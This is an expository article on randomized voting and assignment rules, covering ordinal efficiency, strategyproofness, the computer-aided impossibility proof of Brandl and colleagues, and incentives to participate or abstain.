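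This waste isn't visible in any single draw, because replacing c with a would hurt voter 5 and replacing d with b would hurt voter 3. But voter 5 gains when b replaces d, and voter 3 gains when a replaces c. Since c and d are equally likely, their gains exactly offset their losses.

The welfare theorem leads to the same conclusion. With approval ballots, a voter's utilities reduce to one positive weight, which she adds to the total of each alternative she approves. The totals for a and b add up to all five weights, while the totals for c and d add up to all but voter 4's. The four totals can therefore never all be equal, as they would have to be if the tests agreed.

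On approval ballots, random serial dictatorship passes the ordinal test only if every ex post efficient lottery does. If the supporters of a Pareto optimal alternative come first in the random order, that alternative wins or ties with others that have exactly the same supporters, so every Pareto optimal alternative has some chance of winning. Whether a lottery passes depends only on which alternatives can win, so if this one passes, every lottery over Pareto optimal alternatives does too. When ballots have no ties, random dictatorship can pass even if other ex post efficient lotteries fail, because it never elects an alternative that nobody ranks first.

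### How common is the gap?

When objects are assigned to people, the two tests almost always differ in large problems. Manea proved that if all strict rankings of n objects by n people are equally likely, the probability that random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient tends to zero as n grows. Random serial dictatorship gives each Pareto optimal assignment a positive probability, as it does on approval ballots, because each results from some order of the people, and so the two tests differ whenever it fails the ordinal one.

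Manea's argument uses the arrows between objects. An object is special if, in every Pareto optimal assignment, the person who receives it ranks it first. Any other object sometimes goes to a person who would rather have a different one, and this gives an arrow from the object she receives to the one she prefers. If no object is special, every object has an arrow leading away from it. Since there are finitely many objects, the arrows must form a cycle, so the random assignment is inefficient. Manea then shows that special objects become very rare as the group grows. Several people are likely to rank a given object near the top but not first, and in some order of choosing, one of them will find everything she prefers already taken.

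The result still holds if some objects are more likely than others to rank high, as long as the ratio of popularity between the most and least popular objects stays bounded as n grows. It fails if everyone has the same ranking, because there is nothing to trade.

Manea also considers many copies of a few objects, such as places at m schools of equal size. Suppose each school is s times as popular as the next. As the number of students grows, the probability that random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient tends to zero if s is at most m − 2 and to one if s is greater than m − 1. With ten schools and many students, ordinal inefficiency is nearly certain even if each school is eight times as popular as the next.

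These results concern how often some improvement exists, and the improvement may be tiny. Che and Kojima showed in 2008 that the inefficiency of random serial dictatorship becomes small when there are many copies of each object. But Manea cites evidence that many people can be affected. Pathak used data on school places in New York City to compare random serial dictatorship with Bogomolnaia and Moulin's probabilistic serial mechanism, which is ordinally efficient. About 50% of the students had a stochastically better lottery under the probabilistic serial mechanism, and about 6% had one under random serial dictatorship. For the rest, stochastic dominance could not rank the two.

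This does not show that the tests usually differ in elections, because Manea's problem has an enormous number of alternatives and a special pattern of ties. With ten people there are 3,628,800 possible assignments, and each person is indifferent among the 362,880 that give her a particular object. Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, which makes the tests more likely to agree when rankings are strict. The tests can then differ only if some Pareto optimal alternative is nobody's first choice. If n voters rank four alternatives at random, with all rankings equally likely, the probability that some alternative is nobody's first choice is at most 4 × (3/4)ⁿ. This bound is about 1.3% for 20 voters and tends to zero as n grows. Real voters do not rank candidates at random, but if each candidate is the only first choice of at least one voter, every lottery over the candidates passes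 both tests.

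## From 2001: with ties, ordinal efficiency and honesty collide

When no ballot contains a tie, random dictatorship is both strategyproof and ordinally efficient. With ties, random serial dictatorship is still strategyproof but not always ordinally efficient, as with the five voters who only approved or disapproved. Researchers therefore looked for another fair scheme with both properties and proved that none exists, first for assigning objects and then for voting.

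Ties are unavoidable when people receive objects, because even a person who ranks the objects strictly is indifferent among all the complete assignments that give her the same object.

### A market for chances

In 1979, Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed an artificial market for this problem. People report utilities, receive equal budgets of play money and buy chances of getting objects, such as a 40% chance of one room and a 60% chance of another. The organizer looks for prices at which the chances people buy of each object add up to exactly 100%.

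Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, give a short proof that no other assignment is better for everyone than the one people buy. If one were, each person's chances in it would cost more than her budget, since otherwise she would have bought them. But both assignments hand out the same objects at the same prices, so they have the same total cost, which cannot exceed the total budget because people bought the original within their budgets. A similar argument rules out assignments that help some people and hurt nobody, provided people buy the cheapest of their equally good options.

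The market is not strategyproof, however. David Gale conjectured in 1987 that no efficient and fair rule could be, and Zhou proved it in 1990. He showed that with at least three people and an equal number of objects, no rule that uses reported utilities can be cardinally efficient, ensure that nobody gains expected utility by misreporting, and give two people with the same utilities the same expected utility. Gale had assumed a stronger kind of fairness, under which two such people must also have the same chance of each object.

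### Eating at equal speed

Bogomolnaia and Moulin replaced reported utilities with strict rankings of the objects, and the cardinal test of efficiency with the ordinal one. In 2001 they proved that with four or more people and an equal number of objects, no rule can be ordinally efficient, strategyproof and fair at once. Strategyproofness here has Gibbard's strong meaning, and fairness means that people with the same ranking must have the same chance of each object (equal treatment of equals). With three people, random serial dictatorship satisfies all three conditions.

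Kasajima showed in 2013 that the impossibility for assignment holds even if everyone has single-peaked preferences over the objects, although in an election such preferences make the ex post and ordinal tests equivalent.

If one gives up strategyproofness, the other two conditions are easy to satisfy. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's probabilistic serial rule treats each object as a cake of size one. Everyone eats at the same speed, starting with her favourite object. When an object runs out, those eating it move on to their favourite among the objects left. The share of an object that a person has eaten is her probability of receiving it. These shares add up to one for each person and each object. Any table of probabilities with this property is a mixture of complete assignments, so the organizer can always draw an assignment that gives each person these probabilities.

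In the example of waste under random serial dictatorship, two of the four people rank the rooms w, x, y, z and the other two rank them x, w, y, z. The first pair shares w and the second pair shares x, and both rooms run out when everyone has eaten half a room. All four then share y, and after that z. Each person ends up with a 1/2 chance of her favourite, no chance of her second choice and a 1/4 chance of each of the other two. All four preferred this assignment to the one from random serial dictatorship.

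The rule is ordinally efficient because a person starts eating an object only after everything she prefers has run out. In Bogomolnaia and Moulin's test for cycles, an arrow runs from each object someone may receive to each object she prefers to it. Every arrow therefore leads to an object that ran out earlier, so there can be no cycle.

But a person can gain by lying under this rule. In an example from Becker and colleagues, person 1 ranks three objects a, b, c, person 2 ranks them a, c, b, and person 3 ranks them b, a, c. If all three are honest, person 3 receives b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If she instead claims to rank a first and b second, she joins the other two in eating a before turning to b, and receives a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. If b is worth 1 to her and c is worth 0, she gains whenever a is worth more than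 3/4.

Under random serial dictatorship, the same lie gives her the same chances but does not benefit her. An honest report gives her b with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6, so the lie only replaces a 1/3 chance of b with a 1/3 chance of a.

Person 3's lie under the probabilistic serial rule lowers her chance of getting her favourite, so the new lottery does not stochastically dominate the honest one. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that the rule is weakly strategyproof when people rank the objects strictly, meaning that no lie can give anyone a different lottery that stochastically dominates her honest one. Ordinal efficiency is therefore compatible with this weak form of honesty in assignment with strict rankings. But Katta and Sethuraman proved in 2006 that if people can be indifferent between objects, no rule is ordinally efficient, weakly strategyproof and envy-free. A rule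 is envy-free if each person finds her own lottery at least as good as anyone else's.

Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, found that other standards of fairness also conflict with strategyproofness. With three or more people, a strategyproof rule cannot be both envy-free and ex post efficient. With four or more, a strategyproof and ordinally efficient rule cannot guarantee everyone a lottery at least as good as an equal chance of every object. These conflicts weaken in some large problems. Kojima and Manea (2010) showed that the probabilistic serial rule becomes almost strategyproof when there are many copies of each object.

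The probabilistic serial rule is efficient only by the ordinal test. Suppose three people rank four objects in the order a, b, c, d and a fourth ranks them b, a, c, d. The rule gives the fourth person b with probability 1/2 and c and d with probability 1/4 each. Becker and colleagues give another assignment in which she gets b with probability 5/8 and d with probability 3/8. If everyone values their choices, from first to last, at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the fourth person gains and the others lose nothing. If people judge lotteries by pairwise comparison, all four gain. In Morawski's simulations, the rule could be improved for everyone by pairwise comparison for more than a quarter of all sets of rankings with four people, and for over 90% with seven.

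### From objects to votes

Assignment is a special case of voting with ties, so every impossibility result for assignment also holds for voting with ties. The 2001 theorem requires the strong form of strategyproofness. In 2013 Aziz and colleagues asked whether even the weak form conflicts with ordinal efficiency if the scheme must be anonymous.

They proved a limited version, for schemes that depend only on which alternative in each pair has majority support. With four or more alternatives, no such scheme is both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient, let alone ordinally efficient. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and d, a, b, c. Everyone prefers b to c, so an ex post efficient scheme gives c no chance. If eight more voters join in four pairs with opposite rankings, the majorities stay the same, so c must still have no chance, although some voters now prefer it to b.

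Aziz and colleagues chose the eight voters so that one of them can always gain by lying. If d is at least as likely to win as a, a voter who ranks a, c, b, d can gain by moving c to the top, which reverses the majority between a and c. The new majorities form the same pattern as before, but with d in c's old place and a in d's. Her last choice, d, now has no chance, and her first choice, a, is at least as likely to win as before. Other voters can gain if a is more likely to win than d.

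The ballots in this argument contain no ties. Random dictatorship avoids the problem because it looks at first choices and ignores majorities.

Aziz and colleagues could only describe a tradeoff for schemes in general. Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof but not ordinally efficient. A version of the maximal lottery, a lottery that no other beats in expected majority margin, is ordinally efficient but protects much less against lies. It rules out only lies that replace some possible winners with ones the voter prefers, while every other possible winner keeps its probability and ranks between the two groups in the voter's true preferences.

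Brandl and colleagues then showed that, with at least four voters and four alternatives, no fair extension of the uniform random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof. A fair extension here is an anonymous and neutral scheme that agrees with the uniform random dictatorship whenever each voter has a single favourite.

Their proof uses thirteen sets of ballots. In the last one, voter 1 ranks c first, ties a and b, and puts d last. Voter 2 ranks b first, ties a and c, and puts d last. Voter 3 ranks a first and d second, and ties b and c. Voter 4 ranks b, c, a, d. The uniform random dictatorship gives a, b and c chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If voter 4 pretends to be indifferent between b and c, the earlier steps of the proof force the scheme to give b and c chances of 1/2 each. She keeps her 1/2 chance of b and swaps a 1/4 chance of a, her third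 choice, for a 1/4 chance of c, her second, which raises her expected utility for any utilities consistent with her ranking.

### A proof found by computer

This left open whether some scheme unrelated to random dictatorship might succeed. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, published in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2018, proved that none does:

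With at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral scheme is both ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof.

Under any fair and ordinally efficient scheme, some voter can sometimes gain by lying about her ranking, whichever utility function fits her true ranking. But with at most three alternatives, or with three voters and at most five alternatives, random serial dictatorship satisfies all the conditions, because ex post and ordinal efficiency coincide in these cases.

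The theorem also covers ballots that report utilities. Suppose a fair scheme for such ballots were cardinally efficient and gave nobody a reason to lie. One could turn it into a scheme for rankings by choosing a utility function that fits each ranking and applying the original scheme to the chosen utilities. The new scheme would be efficient for these utilities and therefore ordinally efficient. No lie could benefit a voter under every utility function that fits their ranking, since it would not benefit them under the chosen one. The new scheme would therefore satisfy all the theorem's conditions, which is impossible.

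Brandl and colleagues first reduced the claim to four voters and four alternatives. A suitable scheme for a larger group would also work for a smaller one, because one could add voters who are indifferent among all alternatives, and alternatives that the original voters rank tied for last. Efficiency ensures that the added alternatives never win.

Four alternatives can be ranked in 75 ways when ties are allowed, so four voters can submit 75⁴ (31,640,625) possible sets of ballots. Many of these differ only in the names of the voters or alternatives. An anonymous and neutral scheme must treat them alike, which leaves 60,865 cases.

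The next step was to write the conditions for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" can all be true at once. Here the statements are linear equations and inequalities about the unknown probabilities, which must add up to one in each case. Since ordinal efficiency depends only on which alternatives can win, it becomes a list of statements such as "b or c has probability zero". For each possible lie, weak strategyproofness becomes the statement that the lie either lowers the voter's chance of getting an alternative at or above some cut-off in her ranking, or leaves that chance unchanged for every cut-off.

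The solver could not handle all 60,865 cases at once, but a subset that was too small would not produce a contradiction. The researchers therefore began with one set of ballots on which random serial dictatorship is inefficient and added the cases voters could reach from it through small lies, such as breaking a tie or swapping two alternatives. After four rounds, one solver found within three minutes that the conditions were contradictory.

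A result of "impossible" doesn't show why the conditions can't all be met, and a mistake in the program could have produced it. The researchers therefore had a solver extract a minimal unsatisfiable set, a list of conditions that contradict each other but would be consistent if any one were removed. The list had 94 conditions on 47 sets of ballots, not counting the trivial ones about lotteries. Four different solvers confirmed the contradiction.

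The researchers then rewrote the argument as a proof of about 400 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each logical inference. Isabelle also verified the definitions, the reduction to four voters and the 94 conditions, so nobody needs to trust the solvers or the code that prepared their input. A version for human readers fills several pages, and the researchers think it unlikely that anyone would have found the proof by hand. By their count, Zhou's theorem needs only five sets of ballots, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin's needs eleven.

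### Two steps of the proof

The individual steps are simple. The table shows two of the 47 sets of ballots, with ties in braces. Only voter 1's ballot differs.

| Voter | Ballots A | Ballots B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b}, {c, d} | a, b, {c, d} |
| 2 | {c, d}, {a, b} | {c, d}, {a, b} |
| 3 | {a, c}, d, b | {a, c}, d, b |
| 4 | {b, d}, a, c | {b, d}, a, c |

Fairness and efficiency determine the lottery for ballots A. Swapping the names of a and d, and of b and c, produces the same four ballots, cast by different voters. So a and d must be equally likely to win, and so must b and c. But b and c cannot both have a chance, because moving equal amounts of probability from them to a and d would help two voters and leave voters 1 and 2 equally well off. Voter 3 would get d instead of her last choice b, and voter 4 would get a instead of her last choice c. The scheme must therefore give a and d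 a probability of one half each.

Two possible lies restrict the lottery for ballots B. Suppose first that voter 1 is truly indifferent between a and b. If she votes honestly, she gets one of them with probability 1/2. She could submit the ballot a, b, {c, d} instead, so the total probability of a and b under ballots B must be at most 1/2.

Suppose her true ranking is a, b, {c, d}. If she pretends to be indifferent between a and b, a wins with probability 1/2. An honest ballot gives a and b a total probability of at most 1/2, so the lie would benefit her unless a gets all of that 1/2. So under ballots B, a wins with probability 1/2, b never wins, and c and d share the remaining 1/2.

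Brandl and colleagues continue in this way until they reach four ballots that lead to a contradiction: {a, c}, d, b; {b, d}, a, c; {a, b}, c, d; and {c, d}, b, a. Replacing a with b, b with d, d with c and c with a gives the same four ballots, so a fair scheme must choose each alternative with probability 1/4. If the last voter submits c, d, {a, b} instead, the earlier steps imply that c wins with probability 1/2, b and d share the other half, and a has no chance. The voter's chance of getting c or d is at least as high as before, and she no longer risks a, her last choice. She therefore gains by lying whatever her utilities, which completes the proof.

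### Giving up equal treatment

The simplest way to avoid this conflict is to drop anonymity. A serial dictatorship with a fixed order of voters is neutral, ordinally efficient and strategyproof even in the strong sense, but the first voter always gets one of her favourites and the last may have no influence.

Unequal treatment is easier to defend when people already own something. Donthu, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Assignment Rules*, study assignment when each person starts with one object, such as the course she taught last year. Under the top trading cycles rule, each person points to the owner of her favourite object. People who form a cycle trade and leave, and the others then point to the owners of their favourite remaining objects.

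Donthu and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that is ordinally efficient, gives everyone something at least as good as what she owned, and prevents people from raising their chance of getting their favourite object by lying. The last condition is a very weak form of honesty, yet the only rule that meets all three never randomizes. Choosing the initial owners by lottery cannot restore fairness without losing ordinal efficiency, because Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez showed in 1998 that assigning the objects at random and then letting people trade in this way is equivalent to random serial dictatorship.

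It is less clear what one would gain by dropping neutrality. A committee might, for example, accept a rule that favours the status quo, as long as the rule treats all members alike. The computer-aided proof uses only part of neutrality. Brandl and colleagues did not know whether the theorem holds without neutrality, and the question appears to be still open in 2026.

Suppose voters prefer the lottery with the lower chance of their last choice, and compare the chances of their next-to-last choice only if those are equal. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2014), in *On the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, proved that no anonymous scheme, neutral or not, is then both efficient and strategyproof, even on ballots without ties.

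### Settling for less efficiency or less honesty

A group that insists on equal treatment and full strategyproofness can settle for ex post efficiency and use random serial dictatorship. Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, measured one drawback of this choice in assignment problems where people may prefer getting nothing to getting some of the objects.

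Their example has four people and three objects. Person 1 wants a, or c if a is gone. Person 2 wants b, or c if b is gone. Persons 3 and 4 both want b, or a if b is gone. If persons 1 and 2 choose first, they take a and b, the other two get nothing, and c is left over. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders. In four other orders, person 1 comes last and gets nothing because a and c are both gone. So person 1 and object c each have a 1/6 chance of being left over, but never in the same draw. Every draw is efficient, yet before the draw one could give person 1 another 1/6 chance of c without reducing anyone else's chances.

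Basteck and Ehlers prove that every strategyproof and ex post efficient rule with equal treatment of equals has at least this much waste for some preferences. With four people or three objects, random serial dictatorship never has more, so no other rule of this kind has a lower worst case by this measure.

Alternatively, a group can keep ordinal efficiency and accept that some voters may gain by lying. The Borda lottery, which draws from the alternatives with the highest total Borda score, is ordinally efficient and still gives nobody a reason to abstain.

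A scheme could also give Pareto dominated alternatives a very small chance of winning, but this achieves little if rankings are strict and the scheme is fully strategyproof. If there are m alternatives and no dominated one ever wins with probability above (1 − ε)/m, such a scheme must use a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With four alternatives and a limit of 1%, ε is 0.96, so the scheme is a random dictatorship at least 96% of the time. A scheme that allows ties must also handle ballots without them, so the same bound applies there.

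Lederer relaxes honesty instead, by ruling out profitable lies only for voters whose utilities belong to a chosen set. One of his schemes elects an alternative for certain if more than half of the voters put it first. Otherwise, it draws with equal chances from all alternatives that at least one voter puts first. A voter might abandon her favourite to give her second choice a majority. In the worst case for honesty, every alternative is somebody's first choice, so an honest ballot gives her an even draw among all m. Write u(j) for her utility from her j-th choice. She has no reason to lie if the average of all her utilities is at least u(2), or equivalently if

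u(1) − u(2) ≥ (u(2) − u(3)) + … + (u(2) − u(m)).

With three alternatives and utilities running from 0 to 1, her second choice must be worth at most 1/2. The condition is harder to satisfy with more alternatives.

Lederer also found that, with four or more alternatives, no scheme that always elects a Condorcet winner (an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote) can prevent profitable lies by voters whose utility functions are in the chosen set. This holds even if the set contains only one utility function for each ranking, as long as it treats the alternatives symmetrically.

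Lederer's results concern strict rankings, and his approach cannot restore ordinal efficiency when ballots contain ties. By the theorem of Brandl and colleagues, under any fair and ordinally efficient scheme for at least four voters and four alternatives, a voter can sometimes tell a lie that raises her expected utility for every utility function that fits her ranking. She therefore gains from the lie even if the chosen set contains only one utility function for that ranking.

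## From 2015: which rules reward turning up

A fair and ordinally efficient scheme may have to let voters gain from some lies about their preferences, but it need not let anyone gain by abstaining. Interest in the incentive to abstain began with deterministic rules, some of which reward voters for not voting.

### The no-show paradox

Fishburn and Brams described the problem in 1983 for a rule now often called instant-runoff voting. If no alternative has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest drops out, and its ballots count for their next choices. Suppose fifteen voters have these rankings:

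- five voters: a, b, c
- four voters: b, c, a
- six voters: c, b, a

Alternative b drops out, its four ballots go to c, and c beats a by 10 votes to 5. The five voters who like a best get their last choice. If two of them stay home, a drops out instead. Its three remaining ballots go to b, which beats c by 7 votes to 6, so the two absentees get their second choice. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Hofbauer 2019) recounts Fishburn and Brams's own example, which has 1,610 voters and in which two abstentions are also enough to get the absentees a better result.

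When all fifteen vote, a majority prefers b to each of the others, by 10 to 5 against a and by 9 to 6 against c. A rule that always elects such a Condorcet winner would have avoided the problem here. But Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four alternatives and 25 voters, under every deterministic rule that elects Condorcet winners, some voter can sometimes get a better result by abstaining. Brandt, Geist and Peters later used a computer search to show that the exact threshold for four alternatives is 12 voters. With three alternatives, some of these rules avoid the problem. Plurality voting and Borda's rule avoid it with any number of alternatives, but they don't always elect the Condorcet winner.

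Hofbauer simulated elections under six rules that elect Condorcet winners. He found that profitable abstentions were too frequent to dismiss as merely theoretical, but their frequency depended heavily on how he modelled voters' preferences.

Some referendums have a similar flaw. Suppose a club has 100 members, and a proposal passes if at least half of them vote and most of those voting approve. If 40 members vote for it and 15 against, it passes, but if the 15 opponents stay at home, turnout falls to 40 and it fails. *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy proofness* points to replacing the minimum turnout with a minimum number of votes in favour, so that opponents gain nothing by staying away.

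Brandl and colleagues consider abstention a more serious threat than lying because it is easier to plan and more widely accepted. They concede that one could argue the opposite, since a rule that rewards lies tempts people to behave badly. Abstention can also be hard to plan under random serial dictatorship with ties, because the exact probabilities are intractable to compute and a voter may struggle to compare voting with abstaining.

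### Three degrees of participation

To study abstention, one needs a scheme that assigns a lottery for any number of voters. Write p for the lottery when voter i votes honestly and q for the lottery when she stays at home and everyone else votes as before. In 2015 Brandl and colleagues defined three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

- **Participation:** q never strictly stochastically dominates p for her. In the language of game theory, abstaining never strictly dominates voting.
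- **Strong participation:** p always stochastically dominates q, at least weakly. Voting gives her at least as much expected utility as abstaining, whatever her utilities are, so it is a weakly dominant strategy.
- **Very strong participation:** in addition, p is strictly better than q unless q already makes one of her favourites certain to win. Voting is then a strictly dominant strategy whenever any improvement is possible.

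Participation and strong participation, like the two forms of strategyproofness, differ when stochastic dominance cannot rank the lotteries. If a voter prefers a to b and b to c, and her ballot changes the outcome from b for certain to a coin toss between a and c, participation allows the change but strong participation forbids it.

The difference between the last two conditions matters when voting takes time or effort, because a voter who knows that her ballot cannot make her worse off may still stay at home if it would not benefit her.

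No deterministic rule satisfies very strong participation. If one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, the rule must elect a or b, so one voter gets her last choice and can't be strictly better off than if she had abstained. A lottery can give both voters some influence.

### Random serial dictatorship rewards every voter

Random serial dictatorship is ex post efficient, by the earlier argument about dominated alternatives. Brandl and colleagues proved that it also satisfies very strong participation, even when ballots contain ties. Their proof uses the rule's strategyproofness, but one can also prove the result by comparing the draws directly.

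Taken in a given order without voter i, the other voters narrow the alternatives down to some final set W. If voter i joins anywhere in that order, the voters before her act as they did without her, so the alternatives left at her turn include everything in W. She keeps her favourites among those left, so whatever wins is at least as good for her as anything in W. This holds for every order of the others and every place she might take, so voting never hurts her.

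To see that it helps, let Q be the probability that one of her favourites wins without her. If there are n voters including her, she comes first with probability 1/n, and then one of her favourites is sure to win. Her chance of getting a favourite is therefore at least

Q + (1 − Q)/n,

which is more than Q unless Q is already 1.

Without ties, we can also calculate how much voting adds to a voter's expected utility. The uniform random dictatorship draws her ballot with probability 1/n and otherwise gives her the same lottery as if she had stayed at home. If that lottery is worth E to her and her favourite is worth u(1), voting adds (u(1) − E)/n. This gain is positive unless the lottery already guarantees her favourite, but it shrinks as the number of voters grows.

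### The Borda lottery never punishes voting

Random serial dictatorship is not always ordinally efficient when ballots contain ties. Brandl and colleagues therefore turned to the Borda lottery, which is. It chooses with equal probability among the alternatives with the highest total Borda score. On each ballot, an alternative gets one point for every alternative below it and half a point for every other alternative tied with it.

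The scheme is ordinally efficient because these scores are utilities consistent with each voter's ranking. If another lottery were at least as good for everybody by stochastic dominance and better for someone, it would have a higher expected total score. That is impossible, because the Borda lottery draws only from the alternatives with the highest total.

It also satisfies strong participation. Write t(x) for the total score of x from the other voters and s(x) for its score from voter i. Let x be any alternative that can win without her and y any alternative that can win with her. Then

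t(x) ≥ t(y) and t(y) + s(y) ≥ t(x) + s(x).

Adding the two inequalities gives s(y) ≥ s(x), so voter i finds y at least as good as x. Every possible winner when she votes is therefore at least as good for her as every possible winner when she abstains.

The same inequality applies to groups. If s(x) is the total score x would get from a group of absentees, their combined expected score cannot be higher when they stay away than when they vote, so they can't all be better off in the sense of stochastic dominance.

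But the Borda lottery often gives a voter no influence. With four alternatives, one ballot can change the gap between two of them by at most 3 points, so an alternative that leads the rest by 4 points wins whether or not she votes. The scheme therefore fails very strong participation.

It also offers little protection against lying. Brandl and colleagues note that Borda's rule is especially easy to manipulate, and quote Borda's remark, "my scheme is intended only for honest men". No fair and ordinally efficient scheme can be fully strategyproof on ballots with ties, but the Borda lottery meets the corresponding condition for abstention. It is therefore easier for an ordinally efficient scheme to discourage abstention than lying.

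### Schemes that look only at majorities

Many voting rules depend only on pairwise majorities. The strictest use only the direction of each majority, so a 51–49 vote counts the same as 100–0. Others, such as Borda's rule, also use the margins. Brandl and colleagues showed that using only pairwise majorities limits how well a scheme can reward voters. All their impossibility results in this area assume neutrality, and most hold even without ties.

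A scheme that uses only the direction of each pairwise majority can't satisfy very strong participation. With one voter who prefers a to b, two such voters, or two such voters and one who prefers b, the majority is for a, so the lottery is the same. The second supporter of a therefore gains nothing by joining, and neither does the supporter of b. Very strong participation allows the first only if a was already certain to win and the second only if b was, and both can't be true of the same lottery.

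A unanimous scheme that depends only on margins doesn't always reward turning up. If one or two voters support a and nobody else votes, a must win for certain. If a supporter of b joins the two, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as with a single supporter of a, so a still wins for certain and the newcomer gains nothing.

Brandl and colleagues believed they had found a scheme based on margins that satisfies very strong participation if unanimity is not required. Hofbauer, one of them, later corrected this, because the scheme satisfies it only for up to three alternatives. It is not known whether any other such scheme satisfies it for more. A scheme that did would have to give every alternative some chance of being chosen on every set of ballots, even an alternative that everybody ranks last.

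No unanimous scheme that uses only the direction of each pairwise majority can satisfy strong participation either, if there are at least four alternatives. Brandl and colleagues prove this by reaching one pattern of majorities in three different ways. In this pattern, a beats c and d, d beats b and c, c beats b, and b beats a.

1. Start with the same majorities, except that a narrowly beats b. A single voter who ranks a, d, c, b would produce these majorities, so by unanimity a wins for certain. Now two voters who rank b, a, c, d join and reverse the narrow majority. Voting must not lower their chance of getting a or b, so c and d have no chance in the pattern.
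2. Start with the same majorities, except that d narrowly beats a. Three voters who all put d first can produce these majorities, so d wins for certain. Two voters who rank a, d, b, c join and reverse the narrow majority. Their chance of getting a or d must not fall, so b and c have no chance either. In the pattern, a must therefore win for certain.
3. Start with a beating d, d beating c, c beating b and b beating a, and with the other two pairs tied. The alternatives form a circle, so by neutrality each wins with probability 1/4. One voter who ranks d, b, a, c joins and breaks both ties, which produces the pattern. Her chance of getting her first or second choice falls from one half to zero.

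Even basic participation is incompatible with ex post efficiency for such schemes, again with at least four alternatives, but it is compatible with unanimity. One scheme that satisfies both elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws evenly from all the alternatives. A voter who stays away can neither make her favourite the Condorcet winner nor stop her last choice from being one.

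This last scheme shows that Moulin's theorem does not carry over to lotteries if we require only basic participation. Maximal lotteries elect Condorcet winners, satisfy basic participation and are also ordinally efficient. But Brandt, Geist and Peters proved that no scheme that elects Condorcet winners can satisfy strong participation. Very strong participation is easier to rule out, because no single ballot can change the result when a Condorcet winner leads every rival by at least two votes.

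### When two voters stay at home together

Random serial dictatorship rewards each voter for turning up, but two voters can both gain if they agree to stay away. Brandl and colleagues give this example, with ties in braces:

| Voter | Ranking | If she comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, d}, b, c | a 2/3, d 1/3 |
| 2 | {b, c}, a, d | b 2/3, c 1/3 |
| 3 | {a, c}, b, d | a 2/3, c 1/3 |
| 4 | {b, d}, a, c | b 2/3, d 1/3 |

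If voter 1 comes first, for instance, a and d remain, and whichever voter comes next decides between them. Voters 2 and 3 would choose a, and voter 4 would choose d. Averaging the four rows gives a and b a chance of 1/3 each and c and d a chance of 1/6 each.

Suppose voters 1 and 2 stay at home. If voter 3 comes first, a and c remain, and voter 4 chooses a. If voter 4 comes first, b and d remain, and voter 3 chooses b. So a and b are each chosen with probability 1/2.

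All four voters prefer this. Each still has a 1/2 chance of getting one of her favourites, but the 1/6 chance she had of getting her last choice has been added to her chance of getting the alternative she ranks in the middle. The full vote was ordinally inefficient, and the two voters' absence happened to remove the inefficiency.

The agreement would be hard to keep. If only voter 1 stays away, the lottery is 1/6 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/3 for c. Her chance of a favourite drops from 1/2 to 1/6, while voter 2's rises to 5/6. Each of the two therefore does best by promising to stay at home and then voting. Very strong participation ensures that any absentee who is not already certain of a favourite could do better by turning up while the other absentees stay at home.

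Some inefficient schemes, unlike the one in the example, do not reward joint abstention. A scheme that always gives every alternative the same chance is inefficient on almost any ballots, but no group gains by staying away because the ballots don't affect the result.

Even an efficient scheme, if it is anonymous, neutral and unanimous, can't guarantee that every member of a group does at least as well when the group votes as when it stays away, for all possible utilities. Take three voters who rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. If all three vote, symmetry gives each alternative a chance of 1/3. If the last two stay away, a wins for certain by unanimity. The third voter prefers this if she values a at more than halfway between b and c. But the second voter ranks a last, so she would not agree to stay away.

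### Schemes that are easier to compute

A radio station that divides its airtime between music genres according to listeners' votes needs the exact probabilities, which are impractical to compute under random serial dictatorship. Two other schemes are ex post efficient, satisfy very strong participation and run in polynomial time.

Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, proved this for the maximal recursive rule, which he had proposed in 2013. Each voter divides one point equally among those of her favourites that are also favourites of the most voters. The rule then groups alternatives that are favourites of exactly the same voters and gives each group a total probability equal to its share of the points. It repeats this procedure within each group, using the voters' favourites among its members, until every voter is indifferent among the alternatives left.

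*Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah, 2017) presents a rule of the same name that needs no repetition. Each of the n voters controls a probability of 1/n, which goes to her favourite. If she has several favourites, her share goes to the one that the most voters rank first, with ties broken by the number of second places, then third places, and so on. If several are still tied, the rule splits her share evenly among them.

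The rule is ex post efficient because if y dominates x, any voter who has x among her favourites also has y there, and y has the better record. The rule also rewards voting. When voter i joins, her ballot improves the record of an alternative more the higher she ranks it. If another voter moves her share from x to y as a result, voter i must like y at least as much as x, by the same argument as for Borda scores. Voter i also adds her own share to her favourites, so their total probability rises from Q to at least Q + (1 − Q)/n, the same guarantee as under random serial dictatorship.

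This depends on the way the rule breaks ties. Suppose each voter instead gives her share to the alphabetically first of her Pareto optimal favourites, and the ballots are:

- voter 1: a, e, d, f, b, c
- voter 2: {b, c, d, f}, a, e
- voter 3: e, a, {b, c, d, f}
- voter 4: e, c, {b, f}, a, d
- voter 5: e, {b, f}, c, a, d

If voter 1 abstains, voter 2's share goes to b, so b wins with probability 25% and e with probability 75%. If voter 1 votes, f dominates b, because she prefers f and everyone else is indifferent between them. Voter 2's share then moves to c, voter 1's last choice, raising its chance of winning from zero to 20%.

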